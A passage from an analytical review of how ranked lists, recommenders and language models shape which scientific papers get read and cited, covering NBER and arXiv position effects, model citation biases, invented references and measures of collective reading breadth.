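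The evidence from economics is cleaner. Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of its new working papers, about 20 on average, to more than 23,000 subscribers. It used to list them in the order staff finished checking them, which authors could hardly predict. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) found no relationship between a paper's position and the number or prominence of its authors. No author had ever asked the employee who prepared the list to move a paper up.

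Coming first in a week's email brought a paper 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations than other papers in the same email, after allowing for subject, authors and day of submission. The arXiv figures below are only roughly comparable, because they are differences in medians for papers that came first without an early submission.

| List | Extra downloads for first place | Extra citations for first place |
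|---|---|---|
| arXiv, astrophysics | 53% | 44% |
| arXiv, particle theory (hep-th) | 44% | 38% |
| arXiv, particle phenomenology (hep-ph) | 46% | 71% |
| NBER email | about 30% | 27% |

Differences in quality are much less likely to explain the NBER result than the arXiv one. The estimate for citations is imprecise, with a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or above 50%. Views fell by about 1% per place down the list, but citations did not decline steadily. The advantage may be mostly limited to the very top. First place seemed to bring more extra views when the list had over 20 papers, and academic subscribers favoured the first paper nearly as much as everyone else did. The NBER began to randomize the order in 2015 because of these findings.

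More readers don't always mean more citations. Haque and Ginsparg cite a randomized trial in which articles that journals made free had more downloads but no more citations a year later, though a year may be too short to see an effect. They also cite a study in which research articles covered by a newspaper received more citations, but those it chose to cover during a distribution strike, when readers never saw the stories, did not. The editors presumably chose equally interesting research during the strike, so the publicity itself seems to have increased citations.

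### The Wikipedia experiment

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested in a randomized experiment whether a summary can change what scientists write. They had PhD students write 43 Wikipedia articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and withheld the rest. They compared the wording of both groups with chemistry papers published in Elsevier journals before the upload and three to nine months after.

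An important discovery can prompt both a new Wikipedia article and further research, which could explain any similarity between Wikipedia and later papers. Random assignment rules this out as a systematic explanation. In an early version of their paper, Thompson and Hanley estimated that an uploaded article changed about one in 830 of the meaningful words in related papers. The change appeared in introductions, results and conclusions, with no clear effect on methods. Chemists apparently used the articles to explain how their work fitted into the field. But many experiments in those papers would have been under way before the upload, so the results don't show whether Wikipedia also affects which experiments researchers choose.

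The effect on citations is much less certain. The students' articles cited 107 papers in total, so randomizing which articles were uploaded also randomized which papers Wikipedia recommended. The early version found that papers cited in the uploaded articles received 21% more citations than those in the withheld articles, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A later version used statistical models designed for counts and found a highly significant gain of 91%.

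There are two reasons to doubt the larger figure. The uploaded articles may, by chance, have cited papers that were already more popular. In the early version, an apparent benefit from Wikipedia page views almost disappeared once Thompson and Hanley controlled for each paper's citations before the experiment. Each article also brought in two or three papers together, so there were fewer than 107 independent draws.

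Papers with more earlier citations gained more from each increase in page views, a pattern that resembles the Matthew effect. Thompson and Hanley suggest that readers found papers through Wikipedia but cited only those they thought important. Readers could equally have taken a high citation count as a reason to cite. A second set of 45 articles, on econometrics, drew only about 100 views a month each, compared with over 4,400 for chemistry, which was too few to support a conclusion.

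The experiment tested a summary and its references, without any ranking, so it is perhaps the closest of these studies to a researcher reading an AI-written overview. It suggests that even a short, freely available account can affect how specialists describe their field.

### Where citation counts enter a search

Neither arXiv nor the NBER ordered its list by citations. The loop in the example of A and B is complete only if a tool also uses citations to order its results. Google describes Google Scholar as weighing the full text of a document, where it appeared, who wrote it, and how often and how recently other scholars have cited it, but doesn't publish the weights. Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Ayllón (2016), in *Back to the past*, argue that Google Scholar favours the most cited documents and that its users tend not to look beyond the first page of results, which together would complete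 the loop.

In 2020, Semantic Scholar's developers described a two-stage search. A text search first selects a large set of candidates, and a model trained on users' past clicks then reorders them. Citation counts are among the model's inputs. A highly cited paper can therefore rank higher both because of its citation count and because past users clicked on it when it was near the top.

AI search tools vary, and their operators can change them at any time. An embedding search compares only the meanings of texts, so it has no built-in preference for cited papers. However, citations can affect the results before or after that comparison. A tool may get its candidates from another search engine and keep some of that engine's ordering, or it may reorder the closest matches by citation count, date or journal. A chatbot that searches the general web depends on engines that have long treated links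 between pages much like citations. The tool may also show citation counts to the language model that chooses which results to open, and the model may favour well-known papers even without a ranking.

A tool that searches by meaning may still favor popular papers, but citation counts don't necessarily dominate every ranking. A paper that matches a narrow query exactly can outrank a famous one that barely mentions the subject, and a paper that doesn't match at all may never be considered for ranking.

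### Recommenders trained on their own clicks

A recommender suggests papers without a query. It usually predicts what someone will like from what that person and others have clicked on before. But people can only click on what they see, which the recommender has already influenced. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a tool for simulating recommenders, uses the term "algorithmic confounding" for training a recommender on behaviour that its own earlier recommendations have affected.

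For example, suppose 1,000 people each click on one of two equally useful papers. With the attention curve from the earlier example, the paper in first place gets about 635 clicks and the other gets 365. A recommender that uses clicks as a measure of preference will score the first paper much higher and keep it on top. Its developers could correct for this by dividing each paper's clicks by the relative attention its position receives. Both papers then score about 635 (635 / 1 and 365 / 0.574). The correction requires a good estimate of the attention curve, and it can't help with papers that nobody saw.

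Chaney and colleagues studied this loop in simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Users had fixed tastes and chose one item at a time, based on how much it appealed to them and how high it was on their list. Before choosing an item, they knew on average 98% of its true value to them. The recommenders ranked items by overall popularity, content, the choices of a user's friends, or patterns in all users' choices (matrix factorization). For comparison, the study also included a random recommender and an ideal one that used each user's true preferences.

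They used the Jaccard index to measure how alike two users had become. The index is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. If two people have each read ten papers and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar interests should read some of the same things, so the researchers compared each recommender with the ideal one.

When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would under an ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders were retrained at every step, all but the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, with no added benefit to users. Across the whole community, popularity ranking had the largest effect and content-based recommendations had the smallest. Users who lost the most value generally became the most similar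 to their nearest neighbours, so an average could hide losses to people with unusual interests.

Making users more alike and concentrating their attention on a few items are also separate effects. Matrix factorization and content filtering made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorization spread their choices less evenly across items. A community can therefore split into groups with very similar reading lists while the community as a whole still covers a fair range of papers.

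A simulation can show that a mechanism works under its assumptions, but it can't measure how strong the effect is among scientists. Researchers also hear about papers from colleagues, conferences and reference lists. Chaney and colleagues represented such discoveries by mixing new items into every list, but no one knows whether their mix resembles what researchers actually read. A convincing test would randomly assign researchers to different recommenders and compare what they read and cited over several years.

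Haque and Ginsparg also worried about using early downloads to guide readers. A news site may profit from sending everyone to its most popular articles, but a scholarly site that did so could harm both authors and readers. They thought personalized lists would help, because an article's chance position in a list would no longer affect a whole field at once. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, personalized recommenders did better than a popularity ranking, but retraining them still made users' choices too alike.

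### Older papers and less famous journals

Citations were spreading to older papers and less prominent journals during the years when Google Scholar became popular, which might seem odd if citation-based rankings were narrowing research everywhere. In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Verstak, Acharya and colleagues (2014), all at Google, examined citations made between 1990 and 2013. Articles at least ten years old received 36% of citations in 2013, up from about 28% in 1990. The share rose in 231 of 261 subject categories, and it grew about twice as much from 2002 to 2013 as from 1990 to 2001.

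The number of papers published each year nearly tripled over the period, which should have drawn citations towards newer work. Verstak and colleagues attribute the shift towards citing older work to better access to old articles and to search services listing the most relevant results first instead of the newest. They also cite a study of library web logs in which people who arrived from a search service were far more likely to view older articles than people browsing. That conflicts with Evans's suggestion that searching leads readers away from older work.

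*Reviving the past* (Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues, 2015) found a similar trend with different data and measures, so the trend seems solid. The explanation for it is weaker because it rests mostly on timing. The share of citations to older work hardly changed in chemistry and engineering, although researchers in those fields also got online archives and relevance ranking.

The growing share of citations going to older papers is also compatible with popularity bias. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so a tool that favours highly cited papers will often favour old ones. For this reason, Martín-Martín and colleagues proposed that Google Scholar was partly responsible for the trend. The Google study counted citations by the age of the cited paper and didn't examine whether they went to a few classics or to many forgotten papers. McCabe and Snyder's results suggest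 that, in economics at least, some forgotten papers gained citations too.

The second study, *Rise of the Rest* (Acharya, Verstak and colleagues, 2014), defined the elite journals as the ten most cited in each subject category, with a new list every year. Citations to all other journals rose from 27% of the total in 1995 to 47% in 2013. In the median category, the number of the year's 1,000 most cited papers that came from non-elite journals rose from 149 to 245. *Are elite journals declining?* (Larivière, Lozano and Gingras, 2013) also reports that other journals publish a growing proportion of the most cited papers.

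Some of the increase may come from defining the elite as a fixed set of ten journals while the literature grew. If citations were spread evenly over 20 journals, ten of them would receive half. If the field grew to 40 journals and citations stayed evenly spread, the same ten would receive a quarter, even if researchers were no more willing to look beyond the elite journals. A journal's fame is also a poor guide to how concentrated citations are among papers, because researchers may all cite one classic article in an obscure journal and ignore the rest of the journal.

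Despite these problems, the Google studies are evidence that search does more than send everyone to recent papers in famous journals. Full-text search helps researchers find old or obscure papers that match their query and that they would never have come across while browsing.

### Concentration within a query

Ranking probably concentrates attention mainly within the set of papers that match a query. The effect across a whole field depends on how varied the queries are. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, divided into 50 topics of 20 papers each, and its researchers all browse the same journals and cite the same 60 papers. If they began searching for their own topics and each cited the top two results, they would together cite 100 papers instead of 60, but 18 of the 20 papers in every topic would go uncited. If they all entered the same query, they would cite only two papers.

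Everyone on the NBER list saw the papers in the same order, as if they had all entered the same query. Researchers using a search engine enter thousands of different queries, which can spread citations over a field even if the first few results of each search get most of the attention. This difference would reconcile the list studies with the Google ones, although none of them measured queries and citations together.

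The narrower effect is still a serious problem for someone checking whether an idea is sound. A paper that proposes a method and a later paper that criticizes it will often match the same query, so they compete for the same few places in the results. The original has had more time to collect citations, and anyone who cites the criticism will probably cite the original too. A search for the method's name may therefore put the proposal first and the criticism well down the list, even if the tool is good at finding obscure papers on other subjects.

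## Which papers language models choose to cite

People who search Google Scholar choose papers from a ranked list themselves, but in an AI-written review, a language model chooses them. The model's reference list can lean towards famous papers for three reasons. It may recall those papers best from its training, its search may return mostly those papers, or it may favour them even when many others are available. A better search engine would help if the model can't recall obscure papers, but not if it finds them and still selects the famous ones.

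There is good evidence that models working from memory favour highly cited papers, and that deep-research agents miss much of what experts cite. The evidence on which papers models prefer is newer and comes mostly from one experiment. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models from three companies favoured much the same papers, though it is less clear that they were wrong to favour them.

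### What a model remembers

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 published papers without searching. They gave the model each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many references as the paper had, 274,951 in total. Between 40% and 50% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, about 90% were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

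GPT-4o may also have tried to name obscure papers and got them wrong, which would leave mostly famous ones among its real suggestions. Algaba and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of the most cited works in that paper's reference list. The suggestions still had more citations, so GPT-4o wasn't simply recalling the best-known part of each list. Only 9% of its real suggestions were in the paper's list at all, although they were about as close to the paper's subject as the paper's own references were. Nearly 29% came up for more than one paper.

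These lists can look quite normal. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) used the same data in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* to examine how the works on each list cite one another. Using only those links, a classifier could tell GPT-4o's lists from the authors' lists about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the text of the titles as well, the best classifier reached 93%. A reader who checks that the references form a connected body of work will probably notice nothing odd, because the difference is in what the papers are about. These results don't show which list is better.

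Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten small and mid-sized models on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The median citation count of the models' references that Naser could confirm ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano. The median paper in those fields has between 50 and 100 citations.

That gap probably overstates the bias. Naser asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic, or for the key papers behind recent advances, and a good librarian would also answer such a request with highly cited work. The comparison with authors' own reference lists is fairer, and it also shows a bias toward highly cited work.

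Language models recall highly cited papers better because the titles and authors of those papers usually appear more often in the training data. A model is trained by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and the more often a passage appears, the more reliably the model reproduces it. Everyone who cites a paper repeats its title and authors, as do many blogs and course pages, so a paper with 2,000 citations will usually appear far more often than one with 20.

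Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured this by asking GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. For papers that existed, Niimi compared the model's version of the reference with the correct one, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. If c is the number of citations, the fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 ln c.

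This predicts a score of 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Niimi estimates that the model starts to shift from piecing references together to recalling them when a paper has about 90 citations, and that it recalls them almost word for word from about 1,250. Both thresholds are rough, since they come from 100 references generated by one model, and the upper one is just the lowest citation count in a cluster of near-perfect scores. But if the lower one is roughly right, the typical paper in Naser's four fields is near the point where recall becomes unreliable.

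GPT-4.1 learned titles and first authors most easily. A paper needed many more citations before the model learned its other authors and journal name. The model often got the year wrong even for well-known papers, so a wrong year doesn't show that a paper is imaginary.

### Invented references

When a model's memory is too weak, it may produce a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist. In Naser's audit, the share of references that failed a strict check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But many of the failures were real papers with garbled details, and with a looser check the range was 9% to 24%.

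The averages also seem to include tasks in which the models chose from a supplied list, which would make them understate how often references from memory fail. When the ten models had to name recent papers from memory, 74% of their references failed the strict check, compared with 55% for classic papers.

Models invent references much less often when they are given the papers. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, no model's average rate exceeded 1.2%. Readers can also catch an invented reference by looking it up, but they don't always do so. Niimi cites an audit that found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference among those accepted by major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

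Naser found that a title was real 95.6% of the time if at least three models had produced it, but only 16.5% of the time if just one had. Agreement among models is therefore good evidence that a paper exists, but much weaker evidence that it is the right one to cite, because models tend to cite the same famous papers. Checking that every paper on a list is real and relevant also won't reveal that an important one is missing.

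### What the search brings back

Tools that search before they write depend less on the model's memory and more on the search results. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that seven deep-research agents found with those that experts had cited in surveys of the same topics. The best of the seven found 21% of the papers the experts had cited. Three newer agents found at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers, many of which the experts hadn't cited.

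An expert's reference list isn't a perfect standard either. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) points out that people also cite papers for software they used or as general background, so an agent can miss many of an author's references without missing as much research on the topic. In the same study, a deep-research system found roughly ten times as many of the target papers as a plain keyword search did, though agents can still miss a lot.

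*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) warns that AI reviews rely entirely on papers that are accessible online, which tends to exclude books, book chapters and older work. References that models recall from memory show a similar bias. Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed references in Naser's audit were free to read, compared with roughly half of all published research, presumably because free papers are more likely to be in the training data.

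Many agents also follow citations from one paper to another, which favours highly cited work even if the agents never look at citation counts. Suppose a topic has 200 papers, of which 40 cite paper A and four cite paper B. An agent that opens ten of the 200 at random and reads their reference lists has a 90% chance of finding A but only a 19% chance of finding B.

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) suggests that tools like these may change what researchers cite. To find out how much of that effect comes from the model's own choices, an experimenter has to test the model without search.

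### Choosing among papers in plain view

Alemohammad and colleagues did this by giving the models a fixed set of 120 real arXiv papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded great classics and completely obscure work. The researchers gave the models each paper's real title and abstract, along with an invented surname and a random year, but not its journal or citation count.

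Each model received 120 separate requests, half for a short literature review and half for an argued position on the topic. Each request included 30 of the 120 papers, drawn at random, and allowed at most ten citations. Each paper would therefore appear in about 30 requests, and a model with no preferences would cite it about ten times. As a baseline, the researchers replaced the model's choices with the same number of random picks from the same sets of 30.

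| Measure | Random choices | Eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations going to the 12 most cited papers | 15.6% | 23.3% to 30.2% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.0091 | 0.0120 to 0.0157 |
| Papers that got no citations, out of 120 | 0 | 2 to 20 |

Even if a model chose at random, its twelve most-cited papers, a tenth of the set, would get more than 10% of its citations, because some papers would be cited more often by chance. The models' top twelve got a much larger share than chance would explain. A model that cited the same twelve papers every time they appeared would give them about 360 of its 1,200 citations, or 30%, and the most selective model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, must have come close to that. A paper that appears 30 times, with a one-in-three chance of being cited each time, has about one chance in 190,000 of never being cited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cited 20 such papers.

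The concentration looks less dramatic when measured by the Herfindahl index. The random choices were as concentrated as if 110 papers had shared the citations equally, and the models' choices as if 64 to 83 papers had, so most of the set still got some use.

The models also agreed with each other. For each model, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often it cited each paper than chance would predict. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for noise, and models from different companies agreed almost as well as models from the same one. A single component, meaning one set of scores for the 120 papers that some models followed more strongly than others, explained 68% to 73% of the variation. The researchers call this tendency of different models to choose the same narrow subset of equally visible papers "citation monoculture".

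It follows that using several models helps only so much. Suppose one model's excess concentration consists of a part S that all models share and a part U that is peculiar to that model. If a research community spreads its requests evenly over n models, the peculiar parts average out and the excess is roughly

S + U/n.

With S at 70% of the total and U at 30%, combining eleven models would still leave 0.7 + 0.3/11, or about 73%, of a single model's excess. The measured figure was 72%. The best mixture the researchers found used only the three least selective models and still left 55% of the average model's excess, give or take about six points. The best single model left 60%, so most of the gain came from avoiding the more selective models and very little from combining several.

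### When model-written papers join the pool

The researchers then repeated the test with four OpenAI and four Google models, adding the 120 texts a model wrote in each round to the pool of papers it could cite in the next. They excluded Anthropic's models because these kept exceeding the limit of ten citations. After twelve rounds the pool held 1,440 papers, of which 120 were real.

When a real paper appeared in a set of 30, its chance of being cited rose from 33% to 63% on average, and to 92% for one model. Random choices would have kept it at about 32%. But by the last round a typical set contained only 2.4 real papers, which received about 1.5 of nearly ten citations. Real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%. In a literature like this, a model would come across real papers less often but would be more likely to cite those it found.

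A real paper competes mainly with other real papers for the ten places, so it has fewer strong rivals when they are scarce. This could explain the result even if the preference for real papers stayed the same. The number of real papers in a set varied randomly, so the researchers could test this explanation by comparing the same paper in the same round when it appeared with few other real papers and with many. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each additional real paper lowered the paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. The effect was clear in six of the eight models.

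It's hard to say whether favouring real papers is a bias, because they may have been better than what the models wrote, and the experiment can't separate quality from other differences. The experiment also leaves out the feedback from rankings, because being cited never made a paper more likely to appear.

The models agreed much less about model-written papers than about real ones, with a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.68. Alemohammad and colleagues take this to mean that the monoculture doesn't carry over to model-written text. But the pool grew by only 120 papers a round, so each model was apparently choosing among its own texts. If so, the models never judged the same new papers, and the low correlation is weak evidence about whether they would have agreed.

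### How far the result reaches

The experiment covered one topic in machine learning. Alignment researchers publish in some of the same places, but their literature also includes conceptual arguments and forum posts without abstracts, and nobody knows whether models' citation choices would agree as much for those.

The effect also depends on the limit of ten. In a trial without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from chance. This is partly because the measure can detect almost no preference when a model cites most of the papers. If a model cites 25 papers each time, it makes 3,000 citations in total, and twelve papers that it cites at every opportunity get only 12% of them. In practice, the number of papers available for each citation is what matters, and even a report with 100 references may be drawing on a field with thousands of papers.

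The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Eight researchers who knew the field did 53 of the 120 tasks, and one of them did 41. The twelve papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance with so few tasks. On the same tasks, the models' top twelve received 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts only had to select papers, while the models had to write a text. This doesn't explain the difference, because models that only had to list their choices still concentrated those choices more than the experts did, and some left out many more papers than when they wrote a text.

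The main participant's choices looked random on their own, as did the experts' pooled choices. So the result isn't explained entirely by pooling people with different tastes, which can hide their preferences because one person's favourites offset another's. The researchers roughly estimate that any consistent preference among the experts was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's, but they don't claim that the experts had none.

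Choices that look random are also an odd standard for expertise. When the researchers split the experts' tasks into random halves, the papers chosen more often in one half were not chosen more often in the other (a reliability of 0.03, compared with at least 0.86 for every model). The main participant had to choose from 41 sets of 30 abstracts, and could have produced this result either by getting tired and picking any ten reasonable papers or by thinking carefully and considering most of the papers equally good. The study shows that these experts didn't share the models' preferences, but it can't show that they chose better.

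### Shared error or shared judgment?

The models were probably picking papers partly for their relevance. Every request gave the topic as "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning". The models favoured papers on the core methods, such as *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features*, and tended to avoid applications, such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D. The set also included a paper on lifelong learning in Minecraft and one on flying drones through cluttered spaces. Most people writing a general review of distillation with room for ten references would probably leave those out. However, a simple measure of how much a paper dealt with core methods explained only 29% of the variation in the models' shared preferences, so relevance in this sense doesn't fully explain them.

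The models were clearly responding to content. Alemohammad and colleagues reworded the titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed. When they gave each text another paper's position, invented surname and year, the preference followed the text. These results rule out list position or particular phrases as the main cause, but the models could still have learned during training which papers people usually cite and recognized them from a paraphrase. In that case the models would be passing on the Matthew effect even without seeing citation counts.

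Error certainly plays some part in a model's choices. The invented surname and year accounted for about 5% of the variation in how often GPT-5 mini cited each paper, mostly because of the surname, which was random. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested names more directly. It gave four models the real reference lists of 660 articles, with the authors replaced by invented men or women, and asked for the most relevant papers. Each paper appeared under both male and female names. GPT-4o chose papers with male names more often when one gender outnumbered the other in the list, but not when the numbers were equal. Only the names changed, so the papers' quality could not justify the difference.

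Changing the question would be a good test of whether a model chooses papers for their relevance or cites the same ones regardless. If asked about distillation for 3D object detection, a model that chooses by relevance should cite the detection papers it left out before. If it still cites the same papers on core methods, its choices have little to do with relevance. The experiment used the same broad topic throughout, so it couldn't test this.

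Another test would use papers too new to be in any model's training data. The models couldn't have learned how often people cite these papers, so if the models still agreed with one another, their agreement would have to come from the texts. Several experts would need to rate the same papers independently, and rate some of them twice to check whether their judgments are stable. If the models agreed with one another but not with consistent experts, a shared error would be the more likely explanation.

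Neither test would show whether the list is good as a whole, because ten papers can each deserve a place and still leave out the main criticism of an idea. Researchers could test the whole list by giving readers reviews based on the models' choices, experts' choices or random ones, then asking them what the field has found and what it still disputes. If readers of the models' reviews did as well as the other readers, the concentration would be much less worrying for an individual reader.

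## Wider reading by individuals, narrower reading by the field

A reading list that serves one researcher well can still be bad for a field if everyone else gets the same list. Suppose ten researchers each read 20 papers on a topic. Fifteen of those papers are the same for everyone and the other five are different for each person, so the group reads 65 papers in all. Then they start using an AI tool and read 30 papers each, many of them little cited, but the tool gives everyone the same 30. Each researcher now reads ten more papers than before, but the total read by the group falls from 65 to 30.

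Collective breadth is the range of distinct works that a whole research community reads or cites. Some common measures would miss its collapse in this example:

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers each researcher reads | 20 | 30 |
| Distinct papers the group reads | 65 | 30 |
| Distinct papers divided by all readings | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Overlap between two researchers (Jaccard index) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
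| Herfindahl index of all readings | 0.039 | 0.033 |

The Herfindahl index falls, which normally means that attention has spread out. It falls here because the remaining readings are divided equally among the papers, and losing the 50 papers that had one reader each hardly affects it. Average citation counts would also make reading look broader, because the new papers are less famous. Someone would notice the loss only by counting the distinct papers or comparing researchers' lists.

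The loss matters most when the common list leaves out something important. Suppose the topic has 200 papers and one of them, equally likely to be any of the 200, contains a serious objection to a popular idea. With AI, each researcher's chance of having read it rises from 10% to 15%, but the chance that anyone in the group has read it falls from 32.5% to 15%. One reader may be enough, since that person can tell the others. But a tool that chose papers well might show the objection to all ten researchers.

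The group reads fewer papers than before AI only if the researchers' lists are very similar. If each of the ten researchers reads 30 papers, with s of them common to everyone and the rest read by no one else, the group reads s + 10(30 − s) different papers. With 26 in common, the total is 66, one more than before AI, so the group reads less only if at least 27 of the 30 are the same. Real tools may not produce that much overlap. Even the models that showed citation monoculture used most of the papers available to them.

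### What people read after Bing Chat

The best evidence that AI search broadens reading comes from arXiv's records of which papers people open and which site sent them there. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 246 million views and downloads to study what changed after Bing Chat, the first widely used AI search tool, launched in February 2023. They compared changes among people arriving from Bing with those among people arriving from Google, which should remove any trend that affected both groups. For example, if visits to books rose by 30% from Bing and 3% from Google, the estimated effect would be 1.30/1.03 − 1, or about 26%.

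The estimate was 26.3%. Bing users also opened papers that were about two months newer and had fewer citations. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that language models are good at finding relevant material inside long texts, which would explain the increase for books.

They found a similar pattern in 101.6 million citations from preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science). A text detector identified each author's first abstract that seemed to have been written with a language model. Compared with authors who showed no sign of using one, these authors afterwards cited work that was 0.379 years newer and had 2.34% less citation impact. They also cited 11.9% more books.

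That last difference is small, below 1% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Part of it may come from citing newer papers, which isn't obviously a sign of breadth, since Evans treated it in 2008 as part of the narrowing.

Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish cause and effect. Authors chose whether to use a language model, and the detector picks up help with writing, so someone who used a model only to correct their English counts as a user. The reading data avoid that problem, but a person arriving from Bing may have used its ordinary results and ignored the chat. The data also end in June 2024, before deep-research agents appeared.

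A more basic limitation is that all these figures describe the average reader or author. If Bing Chat had sent everyone to the same few new, little-cited books, the results could have looked the same. The arXiv records could probably settle this, because they link each visit to a user and a document. Researchers could take equal numbers of visits from Bing and Google, before and after the launch, and count the distinct papers opened in each group.

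Authors who appeared to use language models increased their preprint output by 36.2% on arXiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to authors who didn't appear to use them. Any similarity among the users' reference lists would therefore have a growing effect on the field.

### Data from 2025

Several members of the same team later found hints of the opposite pattern. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for works that don't exist, using data up to August 2025. They also looked at the real references in papers with invented ones, because a language model probably suggested some of those too. These real references were to work by more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in similar papers from the same month and subfield. Invented references increased fastest from mid-2024, just after the earlier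 study's data end, and Zhao and colleagues think AI search and research agents may be the reason.

The two results may describe different people. Kusumegi and colleagues counted anyone who seemed to have had writing help, whereas Zhao and colleagues selected papers whose authors had let an invented reference through. Those authors also tended to have published much less, and inexperienced authors may cite famous people anyway. The first team partly controlled for such differences by comparing authors with their own earlier work, while the second compared different papers. I give the first result more weight for language-model users in general, but the second may better describe what happens when people accept a model's references without checking them.

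In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), Zheng, Hong and colleagues followed 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists. The average number of fields a scientist published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. The share of references to work outside a paper's own field rose to 37.4%, about 6% above trend. Publications in the major fields also became more evenly spread over some 3,000 topics, so research seems to have broadened collectively as well as individually.

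Language models may not be the cause, because scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing already worked across more fields than other scientists before 2023, although the gap widened afterwards. The collective result also concerns the topics of new papers, and a field can spread over more topics while citing fewer works on each.

Health informatics shows the same difference between what papers cite and what they are about. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, analysed 69,209 papers and found that those apparently written with AI help cited more references, on a wider range of topics, than other recent papers. But the papers themselves covered fewer topics and stayed closer to the centre of each. Someone looking only at the references would therefore conclude that research was broadening and miss the possible narrowing in the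 abstracts.

Whole disciplines show little sign of a sudden change. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025. The average difference between papers barely changed in physics and mathematics. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become much more alike after 2022, largely because journals had standardized their statements on licensing, data and authors' roles. Removing 105 stock phrases eliminated most of this apparent convergence. The measure may be too coarse to detect narrowing within a specialty, though, because two random papers from the same discipline already have very little in common.

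Computer science papers became more alike, but the trend started well before 2022. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that the Gini coefficient of citations in the field rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, with the break in the trend in 2017. Researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year, long before anyone searched the literature with a chatbot. Many researchers then moved into AI and worked on similar things. If citations in alignment have become more concentrated since 2023, this existing trend would be an obvious alternative explanation to AI-assisted search.

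None of these studies counted how many distinct works a field cites for a given number of references. Data from 2025 cover only the early use of deep-research agents, and papers take months to write, so a large effect on citations could still appear.

### Scientists who use AI in their research

The best-known evidence of collective narrowing concerns the use of AI methods in research rather than AI-assisted literature search. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) studied 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team, which included James Evans, who started the dispute over online journals, trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods. It identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

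These methods include decades-old statistical techniques for classifying data, neural networks for analysing images and, more recently, language models. A biologist who used a neural network to classify cells would count as an AI user, but one who found every reference with ChatGPT and didn't mention AI in the title or abstract would not. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about literature search.

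To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a vector and repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't. For each sample, they measured the distance from the average position to the farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

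The comparison shows that AI papers cover a narrower range than other papers, but not that AI has narrowed science. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, might well cover fewer topics than all the papers that don't use it. AI papers would shrink a field's range only if they replaced more varied work, and at 0.75% of the literature they can't have replaced much of it. The better evidence for the worry is that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, where scientists who want the career benefits may move.

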